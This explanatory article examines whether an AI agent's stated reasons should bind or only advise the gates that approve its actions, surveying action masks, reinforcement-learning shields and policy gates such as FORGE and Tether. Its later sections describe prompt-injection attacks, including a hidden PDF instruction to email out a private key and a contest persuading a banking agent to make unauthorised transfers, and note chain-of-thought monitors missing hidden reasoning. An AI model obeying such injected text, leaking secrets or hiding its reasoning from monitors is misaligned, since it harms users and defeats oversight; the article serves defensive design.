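# Binding and Advisory Justifications in AI Systems That Gate Actions

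## What it means for a stated reason to bind an action

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by issuing refunds, running commands on a server, booking flights or steering a robot. Most agents now have a large language model at their core, which can write a reason for an action as easily as it can choose the action. Designers must decide whether that reason should inform whoever reads it, perhaps long after the event, or limit what the agent can do. Both approaches have been proposed, but they have quite different intended benefits and depend on different conditions.

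### The loop and the gate

An agent works in cycles. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, write one cycle as two equations:

b_t = u(b_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = π(b_t)

Here o_t is what the agent observes at step t, b_t is its internal state (memory, conversation history, a map), u is the rule that updates the state, and π is the policy that picks an action a_t. The action changes the world, which supplies the next observation. Neither equation includes a check on whether the action should go ahead.

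In a language-model agent, the model only produces text. A separate program reads that text and makes the tool call, meaning a request to other software such as a payment system. The natural place to ask whether a stated reason binds an action is between these two steps. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, about its own product, puts the controls there. *Think Before You Act* (2026) observes that many agents have no controls at that point and run a proposed call as soon as the model produces it.

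A *gate* is a component that must approve a proposed action before anything can execute it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) splits the process into three phases: the model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, a checker that is not a language model decides, and a separate adapter executes. Some gates can only allow or block an action, while others also have a middle outcome. For example, the gate in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) requests confirmation when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible.

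Tools often fail to reject bad requests. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a small language model as an airline's customer-service agent in a simulated environment where some tools carry out any well-formed call, including calls that airline policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer writes in about an $80 pair of headphones, and the agent proposes a $480 refund with the note "item arrived damaged, refund allowed under policy". Refunding six times the price is plainly wrong, but the amount is under the shop's written limit of $500 per refund and the note sounds reasonable.

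### A test for binding

A *binding justification* is a stated reason that an action must fit, or the gate blocks it. An *advisory justification* is a stated reason that a person or program may read and weigh, but that blocks nothing by itself. If changing the reason while keeping the proposed action the same could cause the gate to block the action, the justification is binding. Otherwise, it is advisory.

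To state the same test in symbols, let g(a, e, F) be the gate's decision on action a, given explanation e and facts F. The explanation binds if, for some a and F, there are two explanations e and e′ such that g(a, e, F) = allow and g(a, e′, F) = block. If the decision never varies with e, the explanation is advisory at that gate.

*Understanding Cedar policies*, part of AWS's documentation for its access-rule language Cedar, gives an example rule that lets only a user named John process refunds, and only under $500. The rule checks the username and the amount, but not the agent's note giving a reason for the refund. The note is therefore advisory, since a $480 refund by John would go through even if the note were irrelevant or missing.

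A stated reason can pass this test and still barely constrain the agent. Suppose the shop's gate required the word "damaged" in every refund note. The note would bind, but the agent could satisfy the gate by typing the word. Worse, if the word unlocked refunds that the rules otherwise forbid, the agent could grant itself authority by writing a sentence. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) rules this out by design, because its explanations can make the gate's decision stricter but never more permissive.

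When a manager must approve a refund, the note giving the reason for it is advisory, because no rule connects the note's content to the result. This case is harder to classify because a different note might have changed the manager's decision. But the gate is the manager's approval, and the note is only something the manager weighs. Another manager might read the same note and decide differently. Much the same applies when a language model reads the agent's reasoning and raises an alarm, even if the alarm stops the action automatically.

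*LERA* (Liu, 2026), a conceptual proposal with no experiments, makes a related distinction about human judgment. Liu argues that most automated systems are "default-execute", meaning that an action proceeds unless somebody interrupts it, so an approval step that people can skip is merely informative. Under "default-block", no action can run until the judgment has been made. The proposal specifies where judgment sits in the system and explicitly leaves aside whether that judgment is good.

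### Timing, faithfulness and enforcement

Discussions of AI explanations often conflate three separate properties of a stated reason: when the system produces it, whether it accurately reflects how the system works, and whether anything enforces it.

Timing is the easiest to observe. Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, but this text can be an incomplete record of the decision. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why some reasoning has to appear there. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, information moves upward through the layers, and a result from a later layer can get back to an earlier one only through the text already written. A task that needs enough steps in sequence therefore forces the model to write out some of its reasoning. The same paper notes that the harmless part may appear while the incriminating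 part stays hidden. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even on reasoning that the model needed for its answer, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that what the text contains depends on the pressures of training.

A reason stated before a choice can still leave out what influenced that choice, and a reason stated afterwards can be accurate, as when a program reports which of its rules fired. A *post-hoc rationalisation* is, more specifically, a plausible reason that a system gives for a choice it made on other grounds.

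An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Its example is a model with an added component that learned to write explanations by imitating human ones. The component learns to produce convincing explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's decision. The paper describes a hypothetical judge who relies on such an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and suggests that being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination for an explanation.

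*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be correct about the task but unfaithful to the model, if the model reached the same conclusion by another path. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of those measures as an open problem.

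Whether a stated reason is enforced depends on the system around the model. Suppose the agent chose $480 because the customer demanded that sum, and its note reads "customer asked for $480". The note is faithful, but if no gate uses it, the payment goes through anyway. Keeping the note on file doesn't change this. *CAGE-1* (2026) states that logs can prove what happened without showing that any control held at the moment of action.

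In the reverse case, a stated reason binds an action but is not the agent's actual reason. For example, the agent proposes an $80 refund and claims that the headphones arrived damaged. A gate looks up the courier's damage report, finds that the claim is true, and allows the refund. The claim binds because the gate would have blocked the refund without the report. But the agent may have offered the refund because the customer threatened a bad review, and it would have written "damaged" regardless.

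How much this matters depends on what the shop wants. It can stop unsupported refunds with just the damage report, whatever the agent's motives. But to find out whether the agent gives in to threats, it needs a faithful account of the agent's reasons, because a verified damage claim doesn't reveal them. Some designers give up on detecting this at the gate. *Faramesh* (2026) keeps reasoning traces out of the authorization decision because they vary between runs and models, so nobody could later replay the decision and get the same answer.

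### What a gate needs

The first requirement is *complete mediation*, which means that every action must pass through the gate. Half a century ago, Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that computers should check every access to every object. They also warned designers to be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, since the permission might have changed. AWS says Amazon's gate covers the tool traffic that customers route through its gateway. If the shop's agent also holds a password for the payment system, the refund rule doesn't cover payments the agent makes with that password.

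A gate that checks reasons also needs *trusted facts* to check them against, which are records it obtains independently of the AI system, such as the order record or the user's request. In one of Amazon's sample rules, the customer's membership tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, while the order quantity and product types come from the tool call that the model wrote. The gate can test model-written values when they determine the action itself. If the call specifies $480, the payment system will pay $480. But a model-written value that describes the world, such as the condition of the headphones, can be false.

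Even if the record of the customer's message is trusted, it is good evidence that the customer complained of damage but much weaker evidence that the damage occurred. When software has turned a request into a structured record, a match between the record and the action also does not show that the record captured what the person wanted. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) states that its own checks have this second limit.

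Free text is hard to check against a database. An *action claim* is a machine-readable part of a justification that can be checked against trusted facts, for example "item: headphones; condition: damaged; amount owed: $480". The free text around it may stay in the record for human readers, but it remains advisory.

A *fail-closed* gate blocks the action when it cannot decide, for example because the order database is down. Saltzer and Schroeder's nearest equivalent is "fail-safe defaults", under which access requires a positive permission. They argued that a mistake in a system of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a system of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed. Reddy and colleagues chose the opposite and let the call proceed if a gate crashes, because they did not want faulty gate code to stop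 legitimate work. That choice is defensible in an experiment on task success, but harder to defend where money moves and somebody might crash the gate on purpose.

Any gate can make two kinds of error. A *false block* stops a harmless action, and a *missed harm* lets a harmful one through. A gate that blocked every action would miss no harms, but it would be useless. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured something close to both errors on 9,930 commands of the kind an agent types into a computer's command line. The full checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When it checked only syntax and whether the program exists, it flagged no valid commands but caught only half of the invalid ones. Invalid is not the same as harmful, and the checker does not judge whether a command is wise.

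### Guarantees and their assumptions

Supporters of gates often speak of guarantees, and these can hold under certain assumptions. Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that if the decision function is deterministic, sits outside the language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause a denied action to execute. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so a buyer should inspect those. Zhu and Wang claim that a contradicted explanation stops the action, assuming complete mediation, sound comparisons, correct and current facts, and a fresh check at the moment of action. Althoubi assumes an agent that makes mistakes but does not try to beat the check.

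Bhattarai and Vu separate authorization from safety in general, because someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful message. For the shop, a sound gate with a $500 limit guarantees that no single refund above $500 goes through that gate. It does not establish whether $480 is the right amount for these headphones, or whether the agent may issue five such refunds in a row.

### The $480 refund under each design

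The main designs part ways over this one proposal.

- An *action mask* is a filter that removes forbidden actions from the set the system can choose from, and a *shield* is a runtime component, usually computed from a formal safety requirement, that masks or replaces unsafe actions. Built from the $500 limit alone, either would leave the $480 refund available.
- A *policy gate* tests a proposed action against written rules and gives no weight to the system's explanation. It would compare $480 with $500 and allow the refund.
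- A gate that checks justifications against facts would require the agent to claim an amount owed for a particular item, find $80 in the order record, and block the refund.
- A system that derives permitted actions from explicit reasons would start from something like "a damaged item is a reason to return its price", and would permit a refund of $80 but not $480.
- Where reasons serve as advice, a member of staff or a monitoring program would read the note, and the outcome would turn on whether that reader thought to look up the price.
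- Under later legal review the refund would go out first, and the note would become evidence if someone challenged the decision.

These outcomes depend partly on which rules the shop has written. It could add a one-line rule that no refund may exceed the price in the order record, and an ordinary policy gate would then stop the $480 payment even if the agent gave no explanation. Much of the disagreement over binding reasons is about actions for which nobody has managed to write such a rule.

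## Action masks and shields

The most direct way to keep an agent from taking an action is to use an action mask, which removes the option before the agent chooses. The agent then cannot take that action, however good its stated reasons are. A gate that weighs explanations might accept a clever one, and caution learned in training may fail in an unfamiliar situation. A mask outside the agent avoids both problems because it does not take explanations as input and nothing the agent learns can restore a removed action.

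Most of the research comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It repeatedly takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and it gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward in the long run. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, which is tolerable when it is playing a video game but not when it is driving a car.

### Removing an action from the choice

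In this setting the policy π usually gives each action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. Let φ(s, a) equal 1 if somebody has verified the action as safe in that state, and 0 otherwise. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s), summing over the safe actions a′

Suppose an agent assigns four actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first action is forbidden. The mask sets that action's probability to 0. The other three add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second action is still twice as likely as the third. Even if training raised the agent's own probability for the forbidden action from 0.5 to 0.99, its masked probability would remain 0.

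The mask does not change π itself, though. If somebody took the mask away, the first action would immediately be back at 0.5.

The difficult part is φ. It is a single comparison for a $500 refund limit, but it is harder for a valve or a vehicle because an action that does no damage now can make damage unavoidable later.

### Computing a shield

A shield solves this by working out the consequences in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety requirement and a rough model of the environment. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to learn which water levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

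They write the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Part of the tank's requirement reads:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The last part means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. A matching rule covers opening.

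The model can be much simpler than the real tank. In it, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, none when it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. The model omits the heater, because energy use doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.

An algorithm then treats the problem as a game. On each turn, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the system answers with a valve setting. The system loses if it ever breaks the requirement. The algorithm finds the *winning region*, which is the set of all positions from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The standard method starts with every position that is not already a loss, removes those from which the environment can force the system out of the set, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. The tank's game has 602 positions. The finished shield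 permits only actions that are certain to lead to a position in the winning region.

When a tank holds 95 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule at that moment. But the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and if 2 litres flow in each second while none flow out, the tank reaches 101 litres, which is over the limit. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. For the same reason, it forbids closing the valve at 3 litres, which could leave the tank empty three seconds later. A filter that looked only one step ahead would permit both actions, and then no safe action would be left. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

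The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It disables an action only if the model allows some environment in which that action risks a violation no matter what the agent does next. A shield can still cause false blocks, but they come from a coarse model or an overly strict requirement.

### Before or after the choice

A shield can act before the agent chooses an action, giving it a list of safe actions at each step and so working as a mask. A shield can also let the agent choose any action and then replace unsafe choices with safe ones. This later check works with an agent that is already trained, even if the agent wasn't designed for it. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then executes the first safe one.

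Correcting an action after the agent proposes it complicates training, because the environment responds to a different action from the one proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to handle this. The trainer can penalise the unsafe proposal, which discourages it but may not eliminate it. Alternatively, the trainer can give the proposal the reward that the substitute earned, but then the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely because it isn't penalised for them. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

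When a shield corrects an agent's action by replacing it, the agent's note justifies an action that was never executed. A log that keeps only the note and the executed action will mislead its readers.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees and sorted them into three groups. Masking limits the agent to safe actions before it chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, which may be random or come from a simple backup controller. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one. If the shop's agent would otherwise refund $600, which is over the $500 limit, masking would offer it only amounts up to $500, replacement might pass the case to a member of staff, and projection would pay out $500, which may not be sensible even though it is the nearest permitted amount.

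The same paper tests the three methods on two simulated control problems: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. The researchers used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. All three methods kept the system safe throughout. The table shows how three of the algorithms performed on the drone problem after training. Rewards closer to zero are better. The protected agents in the table received no extra penalty for proposing unsafe actions.

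| Learning algorithm | Violation rate, unprotected | Reward, unprotected | Masking | Replacement (random safe action) | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

A different method does best among the three in each row, and for PPO the spread between runs is about as large as the gaps between methods. Replacement performed best during training when averaged over all five algorithms. Masking was at some disadvantage because the researchers had to invent a version for continuous actions, and theirs works only when the safe actions form a box centred in the full range. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Penalising the agent each time the safety function intervened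 improved results for both replacement and projection.

The unprotected agent in the bottom row ended up safe and earned a better reward than the protected ones. Nobody could have guaranteed this in advance, though, and the unprotected agents committed violations while they were learning.

### Agents that cannot see everything

The tank's shield always has access to the water level, but many agents observe only part of their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extends shields to these agents. The shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given what it has observed and done so far. It permits an action only if the agent could still stay safe afterwards in all the states that remain possible, so it may block an action that would be safe in the agent's actual state.

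A shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. If the requirement is only to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never occur, as long as it omits none that do. If the requirement also includes reaching a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible.

Carr and colleagues ran the method in six small grid worlds, with tasks such as getting past a faster robot or crossing a field of hidden traps. They counted at most one violation per episode over 5,000 episodes and averaged the counts across the six worlds. An agent trained without a shield committed 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. With the shield on, both counts were zero.

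The paper also tests removing the shield after the first 1,000 episodes. When the shield was switched off suddenly, the agent committed 1,867 violations during learning and 502 afterwards. Fading it out, by applying it with a steadily falling probability, reduced the counts to 27 and 5. An agent whose shield blocks every unsafe action never experiences the consequences of those actions, so it has little reason to avoid them once the shield is gone. Fading the shield lets the agent make a few mistakes and learn from them. The paper's abstract describes agents trained this way as remaining safe, which overstates the result, since the agent still committed 5 violations after learning. Fading makes sense where a violation is merely unfortunate, and the paper suggests it for such cases.

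Shields also helped some agents learn faster. In the trap world, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one moving at random reached the exit after about 47. In the pursuit world, the shield rarely forbade anything, and a shielded agent moving at random reached the goal only 8% of the time. Even with harmful actions removed, an agent still has to learn which of the remaining ones are useful.

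### The guarantee and its premises

A shield guarantees that the system never breaks the written requirement, during or after training, whatever the agent has learned, if four conditions hold: the model includes everything the environment can do, the shield's information about the current state is correct, the system starts in a state where safety is still achievable, and every action passes through the shield. This guarantee is stronger than any that testing can offer because it covers situations nobody has tried, but each of the four conditions can fail.

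Suppose a plumber fits the tank with a wider pipe that delivers 3 litres a second. The shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102. The shield may also fail open. The game behind it counts any departure from the model as a win for the system, because the proof covers only environments that match the model. In the simplified form that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, a shield that registered such a departure would permit every action from then on. To detect departures, designers can add a second monitor that compares recent events with the model's predictions, as in work by Fulton and Platzer that Krasowski and colleagues describe.

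A shield can also fail when its reading of the current state is wrong. If the gauge shows 90 litres when the tank holds 96, the shield will permit opening the valve, and the tank may overflow. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe system also needs verified perception, which for a camera-guided car is a far larger task than building the shield. Tracking all possible states, as Carr and colleagues do, handles missing information but not false sensor readings.

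The requirement may be too narrow. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers while avoiding or destroying other objects. The shield required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and prohibited it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shielded agent broke neither rule, and its score did not suffer. But neither rule mentions collisions, so the submarine could be destroyed without a recorded violation. The $480 refund gets past the shop's $500 limit in the same way. Designers of every kind of monitor face the problem of writing down the requirements that matter.

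### Learned masks and easier tools

Recent work has reduced the labour that masks and shields require. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) presents an agent that learns to label states. The agent solves puzzles such as Sudoku, in one version from images of handwritten digits. People still write the rules, for example that a number may go in a cell only if it does not already appear in that row or column. A neural network, rather than a hand-written program, turns an image into statements such as "the top left cell contains a 1". It learns to do this from a yes-or-no signal about whether a move led to a violation. The system then masks illegal moves with the same renormalising formula as before.

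A logical circuit keeps the network's description of the board consistent, so the description can never have two numbers in one cell. A consistent description can still be wrong if the network misreads a digit. Across 16 tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes contained at least one violation. On the largest image-based Sudoku, the figure was 2.5%, compared with 53.7% for the best competing method and 100% for ordinary PPO.

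That is a large improvement where no reliable labelling program exists, but it does not provide the guarantee of a computed shield. The network needs examples of violations to learn to recognize them, and Han and colleagues report slightly more violations early in training, before the mask has become accurate. Learning the mask therefore brings back some of the trial and error that shields were meant to remove.

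Pranger and Könighofer (2026) argue in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shields have seen little use partly because the software for computing them did not connect to the tools most researchers use to train agents. Their Python library connects the two, so a user can build a shield in a few lines of code and wrap it around an existing training environment. The user still has to supply the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states, so the first two premises of the guarantee remain the user's responsibility. The library does generate models automatically for one family of practice environments.

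Their shields also work with probabilities. For each action, the library computes the risk of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It permits the action if the risk is below a threshold. In the paper's example, the threshold is 5% and the risk covers the next 15 steps.

This threshold applies to each decision separately. An agent could take an action with a 5% chance of immediate disaster, survive, and then be allowed to take another. After 20 such actions the chance of at least one disaster would be about 64%. A user who wants to limit the risk of a whole mission to 5% needs a much lower threshold.

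If no action is below the threshold, the shield permits the least dangerous ones. A payment gate can block everything and wait for a person, but a moving car has no neutral option, since doing nothing also has consequences.

### What a mask explains

A mask or shield can explain why an action was unavailable. If the valve stayed shut at 95 litres, the explanation is the overflow rule, the three-second rule and the possible inflow of 6 litres. That explanation is faithful, but it comes from the shield, not the agent, whose own notes remain advisory.

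The mask contains no information about why the agent preferred one permitted action to another. In the example with four actions, the second ended up at 0.6 and the third at 0.3 because the learned policy already made the second twice as likely as the third, and the mask preserved that ratio. The shop could use a mask built from its limit to explain to a customer why the agent did not offer $600, but not why it offered $480 when the headphones cost $80.

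## Policy gates that ignore the system's explanation

An attacker can try to take control of a language-model agent by putting instructions in text it reads while working, such as a customer's email, a web page or a PDF. This is known as *prompt injection*. If the attack succeeds, the agent proposes the attacker's action and writes the explanation for it, so the explanation gives a gate no independent evidence that the action is legitimate.

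Supporters of policy gates give the model's explanation no weight. A conventional program checks the proposed action against written rules and makes the same decision whether the model offers an excellent reason, a false one or none.

### Why supporters don't rely on training

Bhattarai and Vu argue that training a model to resist injected instructions can reduce successful attacks but can't guarantee that none will succeed. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single stream of text. Markers show where each part came from, but they are text too, so an attacker can imitate them. The paper compares this to SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Engineers solved that problem by sending commands and data through separate channels instead of trying to detect suspicious input.

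The paper states a theorem that if a system separates commands from data purely by their content, there is some input it will misclassify with non-zero probability. The proof is only a sketch, and it largely assumes that an attacker can always find wording that crosses a learned boundary. A non-zero probability could also be extremely small. Bhattarai and Vu make a stronger practical argument that even a 5% attack success rate is too high when one success can reveal a password.

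They apply the same reasoning to a second language model that guards the first, if both read the same text. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the guard removes one way to persuade it, but the guard's verdicts remain probabilistic.

### Propose, decide, execute

Bhattarai and Vu's alternative is a *finite action calculus*, which is a small formal language for actions. It has four parts: a finite set of action types, a set of types for their parameters, a set of policy rules, and a decision function σ. The function takes this form:

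σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

The context includes the user's identity, the limits of the session and security labels on the data. The model's explanation is not an input, so it is advisory at this gate.

One of the paper's examples is a research assistant that can retrieve and summarise documents, write to memory and send email. An attacker hides an instruction in a PDF for the assistant to email out a private key.

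1. **Propose.** The model fills in the fields of a "send email" action with the attacker's address, a subject and a body containing the key.
2. **Decide.** The checker finds that the body contains confidential material and that no approved declassification step came first. It denies the action and logs the labels that led to the denial.
3. **Execute.** Nothing runs. Had the checker allowed the email, a separate program would have turned the proposal into a real call to the email service.

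The model never writes the real call, so it cannot invent an action outside the vocabulary. The theorem that no model output can get a denied action executed therefore covers invented actions too. Bhattarai and Vu call this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM". The model may still try to send the key, as it did here, but the email won't go out.

The paper proposes targets but reports no experiments. The targets include no executed violations, false blocks on fewer than 5% of ordinary tasks, and a drop in task success of less than 10%. Bhattarai and Vu accept that good gates are hard to write and recommend conservative rules that will sometimes stop legitimate work.

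### Following a secret to an email

The checker in that example needed a label showing that the email contained confidential information, even though the model had written the email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that derives such labels from a record of what the agent has read.

Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language that researchers first developed for querying databases. In a Datalog rule, the statement on the left holds if everything on the right holds:

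Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

This blocks action a if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Two more rules define the second condition:

Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e′), Tainted(e′)

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. This rule is recursive, so the label can pass through any number of steps. HasSecret works the same way, starting from sensitive files.

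In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document and then a sensitive internal file, and proposes an email to that address. FORGE records each event and its links to earlier ones. Because the model had both documents in its context when it proposed the email, the email depends on both and receives both labels. The Deny rule therefore applies, and FORGE blocks the email.

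FORGE treats anything the model has read as something that may have influenced its next action, so it doesn't need to recognise the injected instruction or find the secret in the email's wording. This makes the label hard to remove by rephrasing the secret, but it also causes false blocks. For example, an agent that had read both documents could not send an outsider a harmless note about a meeting.

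The guarantee depends on complete mediation and on an accurate record of events, identities and dependencies. FORGE misses actions that leave through channels not connected to it, such as a raw network connection opened by the agent's code.

The current version of the paper reports these results:

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of a booby-trapped document | Secret sent to attacker | 5 of 5 trials | 0 of 5 trials |
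| Drug-safety research by several agents | Unauthorised database accesses in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, tasks with no attack | Tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer service | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

In the first test, the unmonitored agent leaked data every time, despite explicit instructions not to. But five trials with one small model are weak evidence. AgentDojo is a much larger test, with 949 attacked runs in each of five rounds. With the policy in place, the agent no longer completed about a quarter of the harmless tasks it would have completed without it. A stricter policy lowered the attack rate only slightly further, to 0.6%, and cut completion of harmless tasks to 33.2%. Both policies used the same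 monitor and model, so the difference came from the rules.

Even the remaining 0.9% overstates how many forbidden actions got through, because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's action. After Palumbo and colleagues excluded the attempts that FORGE had blocked, 0.2% remained. These cases involved the agent's final written reply to the user, which did not pass through the gate.

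The customer-service results show that a gate can also help an agent do its job. When FORGE blocks a call, it returns the reason for the denial, and the agent can try something else. However, one of the three models did slightly worse on airline tasks with the monitor on.

A policy gate can use what the customer said while ignoring what the agent says about it. For example, one airline rule blocks a booking that includes checked bags unless the customer asked for them. The rules may contain mistakes, though. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written policy into Datalog, and they warn that the model may drop a condition or invent one, so someone has to check the translation before the gate enforces it.

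### What a machine-checked proof covers

Gates of this kind are easiest to build for tools with named parameters. An agent that uses a command line is harder to judge, because a command such as "run this script" reveals almost nothing about what the script does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. The system records the requests the command makes to the operating system and holds any outgoing network traffic. It translates this activity into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and compares them with a policy. If the policy allows them all, the system makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

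Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. It then copies the company's sensitive inventory into the report file and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the report file received the inventory's "sensitive" label when the agent copied the data.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Some of their proofs hold for any policy. For example, adding a permissive rule can never cancel another rule's denial, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of one particular 24-rule policy, including that data labeled "secret" never reaches a host outside the local network. This last property holds from every starting state and for sequences of abstract actions of any length, which testing could not establish.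 A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so a faulty proof would have failed.

The proofs concern abstract actions and don't show that Tether translates real activity into them correctly. If a program copies a secret file in a way that Tether doesn't detect, the copy won't carry the file's label, and the policy engine will follow its rules correctly but approve an upload that should have been blocked. To look for such gaps, Sistla and colleagues generated random file operations with known correct verdicts and had a language-model agent try to break the system. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third. This is good reason for more confidence in the translation, but it is evidence from testing, not proof.

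People also have to supply the starting labels, and an unlabelled secret file gets no protection. The system cannot detect a malicious edit to a program the agent is allowed to change. It can block background processes and database connections altogether, but it can't yet track the data that moves through them.

In tests on recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Some false blocks came from searches that opened every file on the machine, including secret files the agent wasn't looking for. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a language model to review commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. With Tether's policy written into its instructions, auto mode wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether, but caught 89.2% of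 the attacks.

The perfect score "within its scope" covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and belonged to a type that Tether models. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require somebody to understand the content, which no formal monitor can do. They also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

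### A contest to persuade a banking agent

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test of the Open Agent Passport against human attackers. This gate gives each agent a signed list of permitted capabilities and limits, and checks every tool call against it. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which makes the product and ran the test.

Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. At the easiest level, the gate's policy set high limits and few restrictions on who could receive money, and participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). At the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy, they succeeded in none of 879 attempts.

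These figures don't isolate the effect of the mechanism, because the same gate was running at both levels. At the easiest level, it allowed 581 of the 586 proposed transfers that reached it. (The other seven successes came from a trial period before the gate was fully connected.) The policy differed between the levels, and so did the attackers, since participants chose which levels to attempt.

The paper describes the restrictive policy as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of $0. A gate with those settings refuses every transfer, so a success rate of zero follows from the configuration. The test also cannot measure false blocks, because the gate would have refused legitimate payments too. Elsewhere, the paper describes the hardest level as allowing transfers to approved recipients within limits, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of $0.

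The contest is still good evidence that people can persuade a language model to propose transfers it shouldn't, and that persuading the model doesn't change a policy held outside the model. To measure what the gate adds, an experimenter would have to randomly assign attackers to two agents with the same realistic policy, one that enforces it with a gate and one that only includes it in the model's instructions.

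### Lists of conditions and weighted scores

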